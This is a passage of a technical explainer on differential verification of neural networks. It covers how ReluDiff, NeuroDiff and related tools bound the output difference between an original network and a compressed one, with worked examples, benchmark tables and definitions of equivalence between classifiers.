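If both neurons are on, the outputs again differ by Δ. If the neuron in f is off, they differ by n', the whole output of the neuron in f'. The lower limit is now the smaller of the lower limits of n' and Δ, and the upper limit is the smaller of their upper limits. With n' in [0.2, 5] and Δ in [−0.5, 0.5], the result is [−0.5, 0.5], whereas the table gives [−5.3, 5].

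In both formulas, ReluDiff replaces n, n' and Δ with numbers when it takes the maximum or minimum. This can loosen later bounds, because the table's entries for these combinations keep n or n' as formulas in the inputs, which might have cancelled against other terms. Paulsen and colleagues report that the numbers still almost always give the tighter result.

The last combination, in which both neurons are unstable, causes the most trouble for a merged network. Two facts about ReLU help here. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so if n' is at least n, the output of f' is at least that of f. It also never increases the gap between them, so the outputs differ by no more than the sums do. ReluDiff distinguishes three situations:

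- If Δ is never negative, the output difference lies between 0 and the upper limit of Δ.
- If Δ is never positive, the output difference is at most 0. It is at least the lower limit of Δ or −u, whichever is closer to 0.
- If Δ can have either sign, the lower limit is the same as for a Δ that is never positive, and the upper limit is u'.

For the neuron 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂, Δ lies in [0.5, 1.1]. The sum lies in [−2.9, 9.3] in f and in [−2, 10] in f', so both versions are unstable. The output difference therefore lies in [0, 1.1]. The lower limit falls from 0.5 to 0 because some inputs switch both versions off.

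With these rules, ReluDiff needs only one forward pass to prove that a network equals an exact copy of itself. All the weight changes are 0, so Δ is 0 after the first weighted sum. It stays 0 through every ReLU, including the unstable ones, and through every later layer.

Each rule produces limits that contain the true difference, so the final bound is sound. The program also rounds these limits outward, as ReluVal does.

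### The upper limit the algorithm left loose

The upper limit when Δ can have either sign is much weaker than the others. It allows for f' giving its largest output while f gives 0, which cannot happen if Δ is small. Paulsen and colleagues say in a footnote that the smaller of u' and the upper limit of Δ is also valid. They had not proved this when they submitted the paper, but the appendix contains the proof.

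The proof considers whether n' is larger than Δ, since n = n' − Δ.

1. If n' is larger than Δ, then n is positive and f's neuron is on. When the neuron in f' is also on, the outputs differ by exactly Δ. When it is off, the difference is negative and cannot affect the upper limit.
2. If n' is at most Δ, then f's neuron is off and the difference is the output of f'. That is either 0 or n', so it is at most u' and, unless it is 0, at most Δ.

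Since Δ can be positive in this situation, an output difference of 0 doesn't break the limit either.

The pair f = max(0, 2.1x) and f' = max(0, 2x), with x in [−1, 1], shows how much this matters. The sums are n = 2.1x, in [−2.1, 2.1], and n' = 2x, in [−2, 2]. Their difference is Δ = −0.1x, in [−0.1, 0.1]. Both neurons are unstable and Δ can have either sign, so the algorithm as printed gives:

- a lower limit of −0.1, the larger of −0.1 and −2.1
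- an upper limit of 2, the largest value of n'

The result is [−0.1, 2]. ReluVal and DeepPoly both gave [−2.1, 2] on the merged network, so ReluDiff brings the lower limit 21 times closer to zero and leaves the upper limit unchanged. With the bound from the footnote, the upper limit becomes the smaller of 0.1 and 2, so the result is [−0.1, 0.1].

The true range is [−0.1, 0]. Δ reaches 0.1 only at x = −1, where both neurons are off and the outputs are equal, but the analysis keeps only the value 0.1, not the input that produced it. Splitting the input range at 0 removes the remaining error.

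A verifier that always splits in the middle usually doesn't split exactly at the switching point. If x lies in [−1, 2], the midpoints are 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on, and one box always has 0 in its interior. The algorithm as printed needs five splits to prove that the difference stays below 0.24, because its upper bound on the difference in that box is twice the box's right-hand end. ReluVal also needs five. With the footnote's bound, the first forward pass gives [−0.2, 0.1], so no splitting is necessary. Five splits take almost no computation here, but the computation grows quickly with the number of inputs.

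### Choosing which input to split

ReluVal splits the input with the largest estimated influence on the output. In differential verification the output of interest is f' − f, and an input can strongly affect both networks without changing this difference much. ReluDiff therefore estimates each input's influence on the difference.

ReluDiff does this with gradients. The gradient of f with respect to an input is the rate at which f changes as that input rises. Because the gradient depends on which neurons are active, it can vary within a box, so ReluDiff computes an interval for it. During the forward pass, it records the possible slopes of every ReLU: 0 for an inactive neuron, 1 for an active one, and anything in [0, 1] for an unstable one. The backward pass starts with the output layer's weights and works towards the inputs, multiplying by these slopes and by each layer's weights. ReluDiff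 computes gradient intervals for f and f' this way, then subtracts one from the other.

ReluDiff splits the input with the largest smear value, which is the width of the input's range times the upper bound of its gradient difference. The width matters because splitting an input whose range is already narrow helps little, whatever its gradient.

Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the choice with a small network whose gradients fit these formulas, where x₁ lies in [0, 1.5] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5]:

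- f = max(0, 1.1x₁) − max(0, 0.5x₂)
- f' = max(0, 1.2x₁) − max(0, x₂)

The gradient of f is 1.1 for x₁ and lies in [−0.5, 0] for x₂. ReluVal's measure is 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65 for x₁ and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for x₂, so ReluVal would split x₁. But compression changed the weight of x₁ by only 0.1 and doubled that of x₂. The gradient difference is 0.1 for x₁ and lies in [−1, 0.5] for x₂, which makes the smear values 0.15 and 0.5, and ReluDiff splits x₂. (With the largest magnitude instead of the upper limit, the value for x₂ would be 1.)

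On the whole region, the algorithm's forward pass, as printed, gives a difference bound of [−0.5, 0.4]. Splitting x₁ at 0.75 gives [−0.5, 0.325] on one half and [−0.425, 0.4] on the other, so the overall bound doesn't change. Splitting x₂ at 0 instead makes every neuron stable and gives the exact range, [−0.25, 0.15].

The smear value is a heuristic and can favor the wrong input to split, because a gradient measures how strongly an input affects the output, but a split helps only if it removes some overestimation. Another example in the paper is the single function max(0, 5x₁) + max(0, 2x₂) − max(0, x₂), with x₁ in [1, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The first bound is [4, 17]. Splitting x₁ leaves it unchanged, because the neuron that depends on x₁ is active throughout that input's range. Splitting x₂ improves it to [5, 16]. Yet x₁ has the larger smear value, 2 × 5 = 10, compared with 2 × 2 = 4 for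 x₂.

ReluDiff also computes the gradient intervals more crudely than it computes the forward pass. It bounds the gradients of f and f' separately and then subtracts, the same method that gives loose bounds on the outputs. For two identical networks with an unstable neuron, the computed gradient difference can be [−0.5, 0.5] when the true difference is 0. This can lead to wasted splits but not to a false proof, because ReluDiff uses the gradients only to choose where to split and gets the bounds on the resulting boxes from the forward pass.

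### Three benchmarks

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks. They compressed each network by reducing its weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point, which halves the storage and changes all but the tiniest weights by less than 0.1%. They did not test pruning or 8-bit quantization, which usually change a network far more.

Forty-five of the networks belong to ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each receives the distance to another aircraft, its angle from the pilot's own aircraft, its heading, and both aircraft's speeds. The network scores five possible pieces of advice to the pilot (no conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. According to course slides from École Polytechnique, there are 45 networks because the designers restricted two other quantities, the time until the aircraft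 lose vertical separation and the previous advice, to fixed values and used a separate network for each combination. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

The ACAS Xu queries use the input regions of 15 safety properties from earlier work on Reluplex and ReluVal. In the results below, "Property 4" refers only to that property's input ranges. ReluDiff proved that the two networks' scores differ by less than 0.05 on those inputs, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, but it did not prove the original safety property.

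MNIST is a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The researchers used three MNIST classifiers, all more than 95% accurate, named 3×100, 2×512 and 4×1024 for the number of hidden layers and the neurons in each. They tested both kinds of input region on each of 100 test images. In one, called a global perturbation, every pixel could change by up to 3 grey levels. In the other, three randomly chosen pixels could take any value. The limit ε was 1, and scores were typically between −10 and 10.

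The last network performs human activity recognition, or HAR. It takes 561 statistics from a phone's motion sensors, such as averages and maximum values, and classifies the person as walking, climbing stairs, going down stairs, sitting, standing or lying down. It has one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The researchers scaled the input values to run from −1 to 1, let each value vary by up to 0.1 around 100 test examples, and set ε to 0.25. The network's scores range from −20 to 20.

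ReluDiff checked only the output for the target label in each query. For an MNIST image of a seven, it might prove that the two networks' scores for "seven" differ by less than 1 without checking the other nine scores, so the proof does not show that the networks choose the same digit.

### Results

The benchmarks contained 842 queries, each limited to 30 minutes and ten processor threads. ReluVal and DeepPoly ran on merged networks.

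| Benchmark | Queries | ReluDiff proved | ReluVal proved | DeepPoly proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST 3×100, all pixels | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| MNIST 2×512, all pixels | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST 4×1024, all pixels | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST 3×100, three pixels | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST 2×512, three pixels | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| MNIST 4×1024, three pixels | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
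| HAR | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

ReluDiff settled 88% of the queries, ReluVal 49% and DeepPoly 38%. The ACAS Xu figures are the totals that Paulsen and colleagues print. Their results for the separate properties add up to 122 for ReluDiff and 68 for ReluVal. Each sum is one below the printed total, which does not affect the comparison.

ReluDiff's advantage was largest when many inputs could each change a little. On the 2×512 network, with all 784 pixels allowed to vary, ReluDiff proved all 100 queries in a total of 78 seconds, while neither of the other tools proved any within 30 minutes per query. On the HAR network, ReluDiff took 29 seconds for 100 queries, and the other tools again proved none. ReluDiff averaged less than a second per query on both networks, so it can have done very little splitting, and nearly all the improvement must have come from the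 forward pass.

With only three free pixels, the tools' running times were much closer. ReluDiff took 24 seconds for the 100 queries on the smallest network, and ReluVal took 33. Three inputs are few enough for splitting to work well, and many neurons are stable when 781 pixels are fixed. But ReluDiff's lead still grew with the size of the network. On 4×1024, ReluDiff took just under five minutes, DeepPoly took almost 14 hours, and ReluVal took more than 25 hours. The totals for the slower tools include 30 minutes for each query that timed out.

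On ACAS Xu, the results varied with the input region:

| Input region | Queries | ReluDiff proved | ReluVal proved | ReluDiff time | ReluVal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties 1 and 2 | 45 | 28 | 7 | 11.3 hours | 19.2 hours |
| Property 3 | 42 | 42 | 24 | 175 seconds | 10.7 hours |
| Property 4 | 42 | 42 | 34 | 47 seconds | 6.2 hours |
| Properties 5 to 15 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 1.9 hours | 5.3 hours |

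For property 4, Paulsen and colleagues report that ReluDiff verified about 66 thousand boxes and ReluVal more than 66 million. The average box took about 14 successive splits to produce in ReluDiff and about 29 in ReluVal. Judging by the total times, ReluDiff spent roughly twice as long on each box, presumably because it computes difference bounds as well as value bounds, but it was still much faster overall because it had far fewer boxes to verify.

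The advantage was smaller on some properties. For properties 1 and 2, ReluDiff was only 1.7 times faster, and it left 17 of the 45 queries unsettled. On property 10, ReluDiff took 31 seconds and ReluVal took 53. Neither tool could settle properties 7, 8 and 12.

The weakest result was on the 4×1024 network with all pixels free, where ReluDiff proved 22 of 100 queries. If the 78 failures each used the full half hour, the 22 successes took about 55 seconds each. Queries that needed much more splitting apparently timed out. Halving the range of one pixel leaves the other 783 unchanged, so each split changes the bound very little. Paulsen and colleagues designed ReluDiff for control networks, which usually have few inputs, and they leave open whether splitting one input at a time is always effective for other networks.

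The bounds from the forward pass also get looser as the network gets wider and deeper. If 1,024 neurons each have a difference of up to d in either direction, and the weights leading to the next layer have an average size of 0.03, the bound there can reach about 31d. Three such layers multiply the original uncertainty by about 29,000. In the real network, most of these differences would partly cancel. ReluDiff can account for cancellation among active neurons because it keeps their formulas. For an unstable neuron, it keeps only a lower and an upper bound, so it has to assume the worst combination.

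The 78 failures are more likely to come from loose bounds than from real disagreement between f and f'. The weights had changed by less than 0.1%, ε was a twentieth of the usual range of scores, and the published results list no counterexample for any of the 842 queries.

Even on this network, the bounds from ReluDiff's first forward pass were nearly 100 times tighter than ReluVal's and about 10 times tighter than DeepPoly's. DeepPoly approximates each unstable neuron more closely than ReluDiff does, using sloping lines instead of plain numbers, so its looser bounds must come from treating the two networks as unrelated. Paulsen and colleagues suggested that sloping bounds could be applied to the difference, which Paulsen and Wang did later that year.

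## September 2020: NeuroDiff keeps the bounds symbolic

At unstable neurons, ReluDiff usually replaces the formulas for the difference with two numbers, and the resulting error grows through the later layers. NeuroDiff, which Paulsen and Wang presented at a software engineering conference in September 2020, keeps formulas even at these neurons. It also adds variables that let errors from the same neuron cancel in later layers. The weighted-sum step and the input splitting work as in ReluDiff, and f and f' must still have the same shape.

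Paulsen and Wang explain the method with a small network, which they again compress by rounding every weight to a whole number. Both inputs lie in [−2, 2].

| Neuron | Original network f | Compressed network f' |
|---|---|---|
| A | max(0, 1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂) | max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂) |
| B | max(0, 1.1x₁ + x₂) | max(0, x₁ + x₂) |
| C | max(0, 2.1A − B) | max(0, 2A − B) |
| D | max(0, 0.9A + 1.1B) | max(0, A + B) |
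| Output | C − D | C − D |

The true difference between the outputs runs from about −1.07 to 0.62, but ReluDiff gives [−3.11, 2.56]. Neuron A causes much of the excess. Its two versions differ by at most 0.4 in either direction. This difference reaches C with weight 2 and D with weight 1, and the output subtracts D from C. ReluDiff does not track that C and D receive the same difference, so it allows for 2 × 0.4 at C and 0.4 in the opposite direction at D, or 1.2 in total. When C and D are both on, the real effect is at most (2 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.4.

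### Sloped bounds on the difference

As before, n is a neuron's weighted sum in f, and n + Δ is the sum in f'. The difference after the ReLU is

z = max(0, n + Δ) − max(0, n)

Plotted above a plane with axes n and Δ, z forms a surface with four flat pieces:

- If both neurons are on, z = Δ.
- If both are off, z = 0.
- If only the neuron in f is on, z = −n.
- If only the neuron in f' is on, z = n + Δ.

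When both neurons are unstable, ReluDiff encloses this surface between two horizontal planes. NeuroDiff tilts the planes so that they rise with Δ. They don't need to depend on n, because z always lies between 0 and Δ.

Before the ReLU, NeuroDiff bounds Δ below by a formula L and above by a formula U, both linear in the network's inputs. It replaces them according to their signs over the input region. In each column below, l and u are the lowest and highest values of that column's formula.

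| Sign of the formula | New upper bound, from U | New lower bound, from L |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | U | 0 |
| Never positive | 0 | L |
| Can be either | u(U − l)/(u − l) | −l(L − u)/(u − l) |

The proof for the upper bound has two steps. The first is to show that z never exceeds the larger of 0 and Δ:

1. Suppose Δ is at least 0. If n is also at least 0, both neurons are on and z = Δ. If n is negative, the neuron in f is off and z is either 0 or n + Δ, which is less than Δ.
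2. Suppose Δ is negative. The sum in f' is then smaller than the sum in f, and since ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, z is at most 0.

Any formula that is always at least 0 and at least U is therefore a sound upper bound. U works if it is never negative, and 0 works if U is never positive. Otherwise, the bound is a straight line that equals 0 when U = l and u when U = u, so it is never negative. It exceeds U by −l(u − U)/(u − l), which is never negative because l is below 0 and U is at most u. The lower bound is built the same way, with the signs reversed.

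This line has the same form as the one DeepPoly uses for a single ReLU, but its variable is Δ instead of n. The choice affects the line's maximum error, which is −ul/(u − l) and occurs where the variable equals 0. At neuron A, n lies in [−7.6, 7.6], so a line in n would be up to 3.8 too high. Δ lies in [−0.4, 0.4], so NeuroDiff's line is at most 0.2 above the larger of 0 and Δ.

The difference at A before the ReLU is exactly 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, so L and U are the same. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.2 and a lower bound of 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ − 0.2. (The paper misprints the upper one as 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.2.)

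### Where the slope helps

For the earlier pair max(0, 2.1x) and max(0, 2x), with x in [−1, 1], Δ is −0.1x. ReluDiff's best bound on the output difference was [−0.1, 0.1], which is 0.2 wide for every x. NeuroDiff's bounds are −0.05x − 0.05 and −0.05x + 0.05, which are 0.1 apart.

The slope helps in later layers, where terms in x can cancel. If this neuron were the output, substituting the extreme values of x would give [−0.1, 0.1] again. Suppose instead that the next layer adds this neuron's output to that of another neuron, which computes x + 3 in f and 1.05x + 3 in f'. The second neuron is always active, and its difference is 0.05x. NeuroDiff's terms in x cancel, leaving [−0.05, 0.05]. ReluDiff adds 0.05x to [−0.1, 0.1] and gets [−0.15, 0.15], which is three times as wide. The true range is [−0.05, 0].

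NeuroDiff uses tighter bounds when one of the two neurons is active throughout the region. If the neuron in f is active, z = max(−n, Δ), as Paulsen and colleagues had shown for ReluDiff. Here z is never below Δ, so L remains a valid lower bound whatever its sign. If the neuron in f' is active, z = min(n', Δ), which is never above Δ, so U remains a valid upper bound.

The opposite bound can sometimes improve as well. Suppose the neuron in f is active and n is never below m. Then z is at most the larger of −m and Δ, so the upper line can start at −m instead of 0:

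−m + (u + m)(U − l)/(u − l)

This applies if −m lies between l and u. A mirror-image rule raises the lower bound when the neuron in f' is active.

In an example from the previous section, n was in [0.5, 4] and Δ was in [−1, 0.2]. ReluDiff bounded z by [−1, 0.2] for every input. With m = 0.5, NeuroDiff's upper line runs from −0.5 at Δ = −1 to 0.2 at Δ = 0.2, and its lower bound is Δ. So z must lie in [−1, −0.5] when Δ = −1 and must equal 0.2 when Δ = 0.2.

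### Variables for hidden neurons

Sloped bounds narrow the example network's difference bound to [−1.97, 1.42], but they don't solve the problem at neuron A. A's bounds now consist of a formula, 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂, and an error allowance of 0.2 in either direction. Later layers can cancel the formula but not the allowance. C doubles the allowance to 0.4, D keeps it at 0.2, and the subtraction adds the two, giving 0.6, even though both come from A.

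NeuroDiff therefore gives the difference at A its own variable, x₃, and stores the two formulas as limits on x₃. C now contains 2x₃ and D contains x₃. Subtracting them would leave a single x₃ and an allowance of 0.2, but the ReLUs at C and D are unstable and their sloped bounds scale x₃ by different factors, so the x₃ terms only partly cancel. NeuroDiff replaces x₃ with its limits only at the end, and gets [−1.65, 1.18].

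| Method | Difference bound | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding each network separately | [−21.83, 21.12] | 42.95 |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] | 5.67 |
| Sloped bounds | [−1.97, 1.42] | 3.39 |
| Sloped bounds and x₃ | [−1.65, 1.18] | 2.83 |
| True range | [−1.07, 0.62] | 1.69 |

Adding a variable at every unstable neuron can make the bounds worse, because a new variable erases older ones. If NeuroDiff introduced x₄ for the difference at D, the limits on x₄ would contain x₃. NeuroDiff doesn't allow one added variable to refer to another, so it would first replace x₃ in those limits with x₃'s own limits. The output would then contain x₃ from C and x₄ from D, which could not cancel. If NeuroDiff did allow such references, it would have to substitute one variable after another whenever it needed a number, which would be slow when repeating the analysis on thousands of boxes.

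Each variable also enlarges the matrices that NeuroDiff multiplies, and these multiplications take most of its running time. Paulsen and Wang therefore add variables only for the first N unstable neurons, starting from the earliest layer, where errors have the most layers left in which to grow. If layer k has N_k unstable neurons, the limit is

N = N₁ + N₂/2 + N₃/3 + …

With 60 unstable neurons in each of four layers, N is 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125. That covers the first two layers and five neurons of the third. The formula is a rule of thumb, and a poor choice of N can make the analysis slower or less precise but cannot make a proof unsound.

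### Results on aircraft and digit networks

Paulsen and Wang used the same 49 networks as the ReluDiff experiments, again compressed from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. NeuroDiff bounds the neurons' values with the method from Neurify, a single-network verifier whose bounds are tighter than ReluVal's. To separate this improvement from their own, they also built ReluDiff+, which is ReluDiff with Neurify's value bounds. Each query had up to 30 minutes and 12 processor threads.

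The NeuroDiff paper reports that ReluDiff+ was slightly but consistently better than ReluDiff. On the largest digit network, the improvement looks larger. When every pixel could change by up to 3 grey levels, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 queries with a limit of 1. ReluDiff+ proves an average limit of 0.59 in its first forward pass, so it could probably settle most of these queries without splitting. Some of the progress since January therefore seems to come from Neurify's bounds.

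On the ACAS Xu networks, NeuroDiff proved all 143 queries with the original limit of 0.05, and ReluDiff+ proved 141. Paulsen and Wang also tried a stricter limit of 0.01.

| Input region, limit 0.01 | Queries | NeuroDiff proved | ReluDiff+ proved | NeuroDiff time | ReluDiff+ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | 45 | 41 | 15 | 3.2 hours | 15.5 hours |
| Property 3 | 42 | 42 | 35 | 14 seconds | 3.8 hours |
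| Property 4 | 42 | 42 | 37 | 4 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| Other properties | 14 | 13 | 4 | 1.5 hours | 5.0 hours |
| Total | 143 | 138 | 91 | 4.6 hours | 26.8 hours |

NeuroDiff thus proved 47 more queries than ReluDiff+, although the paper's text gives the gain as 53. When NeuroDiff cannot finish a proof, it returns "undetermined" without a counterexample. Paulsen and Wang suggest adding a gradient-based search for counterexamples. Li and colleagues criticize both ReluDiff and NeuroDiff for giving no diagnosis when a proof fails.

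For the digit classifiers, the researchers focused on the 4×1024 network because both tools handled the smaller ones easily. NeuroDiff was sometimes a few seconds slower on the easy queries because of its extra variables. In one experiment, some randomly chosen pixels could take any value, and the limit was again 1.

| Free pixels | NeuroDiff proved | ReluDiff+ proved | NeuroDiff time | ReluDiff+ time |
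|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 100 | 4 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 18 | 100 | 88 | 9 minutes | 9.6 hours |
| 21 | 100 | 30 | 17 minutes | 40 hours |
| 24 | 99 | 1 | 2.2 hours | 50 hours |
| 27 | 83 | 0 | 14 hours | 50 hours |

The ReluDiff experiments used at most three free pixels. NeuroDiff reaches its limit at 27 free pixels, where its running time rises sixfold and 17 queries remain unresolved.

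### The separate effect of each technique

Paulsen and Wang also measured the smallest limit each version could prove in one forward pass, without splitting. In this test, all 784 pixels of the image could change by the amount in the left column, and each result is an average.

| Grey levels | ReluDiff+ | Sloped bounds only | Variables only | Both (NeuroDiff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
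| 4 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 2.29 | 1.47 | 2.19 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 3.02 | 1.92 | 2.96 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 3.80 | 2.39 | 3.77 | 1.30 |

These averages largely predict the results of the full runs, in which the tools could split but had to prove a limit of 1. ReluDiff+ began to struggle at 4 grey levels, where its average passes 1, while NeuroDiff handled up to 6. Splitting evidently helps little when all 784 inputs can vary. Going from 4 to 6 grey levels multiplies the volume of the input region by 1.5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹³⁸.

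When pixels change by 8 grey levels, variables alone improve the bound by less than 1%, but adding them to the sloped bounds reduces it from 2.39 to 1.30. This is probably because a variable helps only if it stays in the formulas until its terms can cancel. ReluDiff+ replaces formulas with numbers at most unstable neurons, which removes any variables in them, while sloped bounds keep the variables. This explanation also fits Paulsen and Wang's observation that variables alone work well when most neurons are stable, as they are when pixels change by only 3 grey levels.

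The paper's summary describes NeuroDiff as up to 1,000 times faster and 5 times more accurate than the earlier tool. The tables support the speed claim, but every average speedup above 1,000 includes queries on which ReluDiff+ ran out of time. For property 5 with the limit of 0.01, NeuroDiff took 0.3 seconds and ReluDiff+ timed out after 30 minutes, so the real ratio is unknown but at least about 5,500. Where neither tool timed out, the largest average speedup in the tables is 196.

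The largest average improvement in a bound in the tables is 2.93 times, short of a fivefold gain in accuracy, and Paulsen and Wang describe the forward pass as two to three times more accurate. The figure of 5 may refer to the change in the ACAS Xu limit from 0.05 to 0.01, or to individual queries. Like the ReluDiff experiments, NeuroDiff's did not include pruning or 8-bit quantization. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) later compared NeuroDiff with their own tool, VeryDiff, in *Revisiting Differential Verification*.

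### Sigmoid, tanh and recurrent networks

NeuroDiff's rules depend on ReLU being made of two straight pieces, but two other common activation functions, sigmoid and tanh, are S-shaped curves. *DiffRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) bounded differences for both two months before the NeuroDiff conference. It mainly targeted recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and feed each step's result into the next.

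For a sigmoid σ, the tool has to bound σ(n + Δ) − σ(n). σ always rises, so this difference is largest at the highest Δ and smallest at the lowest. For a fixed positive Δ, the difference rises with n until n = −Δ/2, where n and n + Δ are on either side of the steepest part of the curve, and then falls. Its largest value is at this peak if the range of n includes it, and otherwise at the end of the range nearest to it. The possible signs and positions give 12 cases, each with a ready-made formula.

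Suppose n lies in [−2, 3] and Δ in [−0.1, 0.1]. The sigmoid is steepest at 0, which is within range, so the difference between the two sigmoids lies in about [−0.025, 0.025]. Bounding them separately and subtracting would give about [−0.84, 0.84]. But DiffRNN's bounds, like ReluDiff's, are plain numbers, so they don't record how the difference depends on the inputs.

LSTMs, a more complex kind of recurrent network, multiply sigmoid and tanh values together, which leaves too many cases to work out in advance, so DiffRNN uses a numerical optimizer to estimate the largest and smallest differences. Because the optimizer can miss the true extremes, a solver called dReal then tries to prove that the estimates are valid bounds, and DiffRNN widens them slightly until the proof succeeds.

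Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested 30 networks, including 12 ordinary feed-forward ones, with weights again rounded to 16 bits. DiffRNN proved about 2,890 of 3,000 queries, while the single-network verifiers CROWN and POPQORN proved about 1,130. On LSTMs for human activity recognition, DiffRNN proved all 600 queries and POPQORN proved none. On LSTMs that read handwritten digits, both tools failed completely. DiffRNN's difference bounds became loose after two steps of the sequence, and dReal then had to search much larger regions. The researchers say DiffRNN can handle recurrent networks with one layer and sequences of up to 20 steps.

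### Automatic bounds for newer functions

Many newer networks use smooth functions such as GELU or Swish, which dip slightly below 0 before rising. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) automated the search for sloped bounds on any such function. For an upper bound, LinSyn samples points on the curve and finds the line above all of them with the least area beneath it. The curve may rise above this line between samples, so LinSyn estimates the largest gap, raises the line by that amount and uses dReal to prove that the new line is a valid bound.

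The main alternative was AutoLiRPA, which bounds a complicated function by combining bounds on its parts. For example, Swish is x multiplied by sigmoid(x), and bounding the sigmoid separately discards some of the information that both factors depend on the same x. LinSyn bounds the function as a whole. On a digit classifier with GELU, it certified 72% of the tested images as robust, compared with AutoLiRPA's 1%, but took 814 seconds instead of 359.

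Calling a solver for every neuron is slow. In *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification*, Paulsen and Wang (2022) did this work in advance. For each activation function, their program learns formulas that turn any input interval between −10 and 10 into a pair of sloped bounds. It then calculates the formulas' maximum error and shifts them by that amount, so a verifier can use them without a solver.

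The conference talk *Differential Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, 2023) presented automatic bounds of this kind as a way to extend differential verification beyond feed-forward ReLU networks. The two 2022 papers tested such bounds only on the robustness of single networks. LinSyn accepts functions of several variables, so it could in principle produce sloped bounds directly on the difference σ(n + Δ) − σ(n), which is a function of n and Δ. Bounding each network's GELU separately and subtracting would bring back the error that differential verification avoids.

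Other researchers have worked out such bounds by hand. *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) describes DiffPoly, which tracks differences for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but between two runs of the same network on different inputs. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) compares a network that uses GELU with a version that uses a polynomial instead so that it can run on encrypted data. Its difference bound requires limits on GELU's slope, because changing the input by Δ changes the output by Δ times the slope at some point in between. Over an interval, the slope can reach its extremes only at the two ends or at ±√2, where the curve switches between bending upward and bending downward, so checking at most four points is enough. Over all inputs, the slope stays between about −0.13 and 1.13, so GELU can enlarge a difference by at most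 13%, whereas ReLU never enlarges one.

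## 2020–2024: from a small difference to the same decision

A difference bound limits how far apart two networks' scores can be, but users of a classifier usually care only about which class it predicts. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers defined several kinds of agreement between networks, proved that the main ones are hard to verify in the worst case, and built verifiers that check them without comparing weights.

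### ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence

Two networks are ε-equivalent on an input region if their outputs differ by less than ε on every input in it. A classifier has several outputs, so the definition also needs a rule for combining their differences. The usual rule takes the largest difference, so every score in f' must be within ε of the corresponding score in f. Another rule adds up the absolute differences.

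*Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions* (Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz, 2020) also defined a property for classifiers, which later papers call Top-1 equivalence. It requires f and f' to choose the same class on every input in the region, even if their scores differ.

A small difference in scores does not guarantee the same decision, or vice versa. If the original network f gives two classes scores of 2.1 and 2.0, and the compressed network f' gives them 2.0 and 2.1, each score has moved by only 0.1 but the choice has changed. If f' multiplies every score of f by 10, the two networks always choose the same class, but scores of 2 and 1 become 20 and 10.

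The properties also behave differently when engineers compress a network in stages. If pruning moves every score by less than 0.3, and quantizing the result moves every score by less than 0.3 again, the two proofs guarantee only that the final network's scores are within 0.6 of the original's. If each stage is instead proved top-1 equivalent to the one before, the final network is top-1 equivalent to the original, however many stages there are.

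Some variants are weaker than Top-1 equivalence. Top-k equivalence, from the same 2020 paper, requires only that f's top class be among the k highest-scoring classes of f'. *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (2024) defines a one-way relation in which one network must correctly classify every input in the region that the other classifies correctly. This allows a compressed network to correct the original's mistakes, whereas Top-1 equivalence counts those corrections as violations.

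### The margin that f needs

A difference bound proves that f' chooses the same class as f if f's margin is large enough. Suppose that, throughout the region, each output of f' differs from the corresponding output of f by less than ε, and f's margin is at least 2ε. Let i be the class that f chooses for some input x, and j any other class. Then f'_i(x) > f_i(x) − ε ≥ f_j(x) + ε > f'_j(x), so f' also chooses i.

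1. The score of i in f' is more than fᵢ − ε.
2. The score of j in f' is less than fⱼ + ε.
3. The gap between them in f' is therefore more than fᵢ − fⱼ − 2ε, which is at least 0.

Suppose each class score in the compressed network f' differs from the score in the original network f by less than ε. If the top class i in f leads every other class by at least 2ε, then i also has the highest score in f'. For example, if f scores its top two classes 1.8 and 1.0, the margin is 0.8. With ε = 0.3, the top score stays above 1.5 in f' and the other stays below 1.3, so both networks choose the same class. With ε = 0.5, the scores could become 1.35 and 1.45, which would change the choice. The bound doesn't prove that this happens, but it can't rule it out.

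Using a single ε for all outputs can require a larger margin than necessary. Suppose compression changes the chosen class's score by between −0.1 and 0.4, and its rival's score by between −0.3 and 0.2. The largest possible change is 0.4, so the rule requires a margin of 0.8. But the gap between the two scores can shrink by at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so any margin above 0.3 is enough. A verifier can get a still tighter bound by adding a final layer to both networks that subtracts the rival's score from the chosen one, then bounding the difference between the two gaps. This accounts for changes that cancel out, as when compression raises both scores by 0.4 and leaves the gap unchanged.

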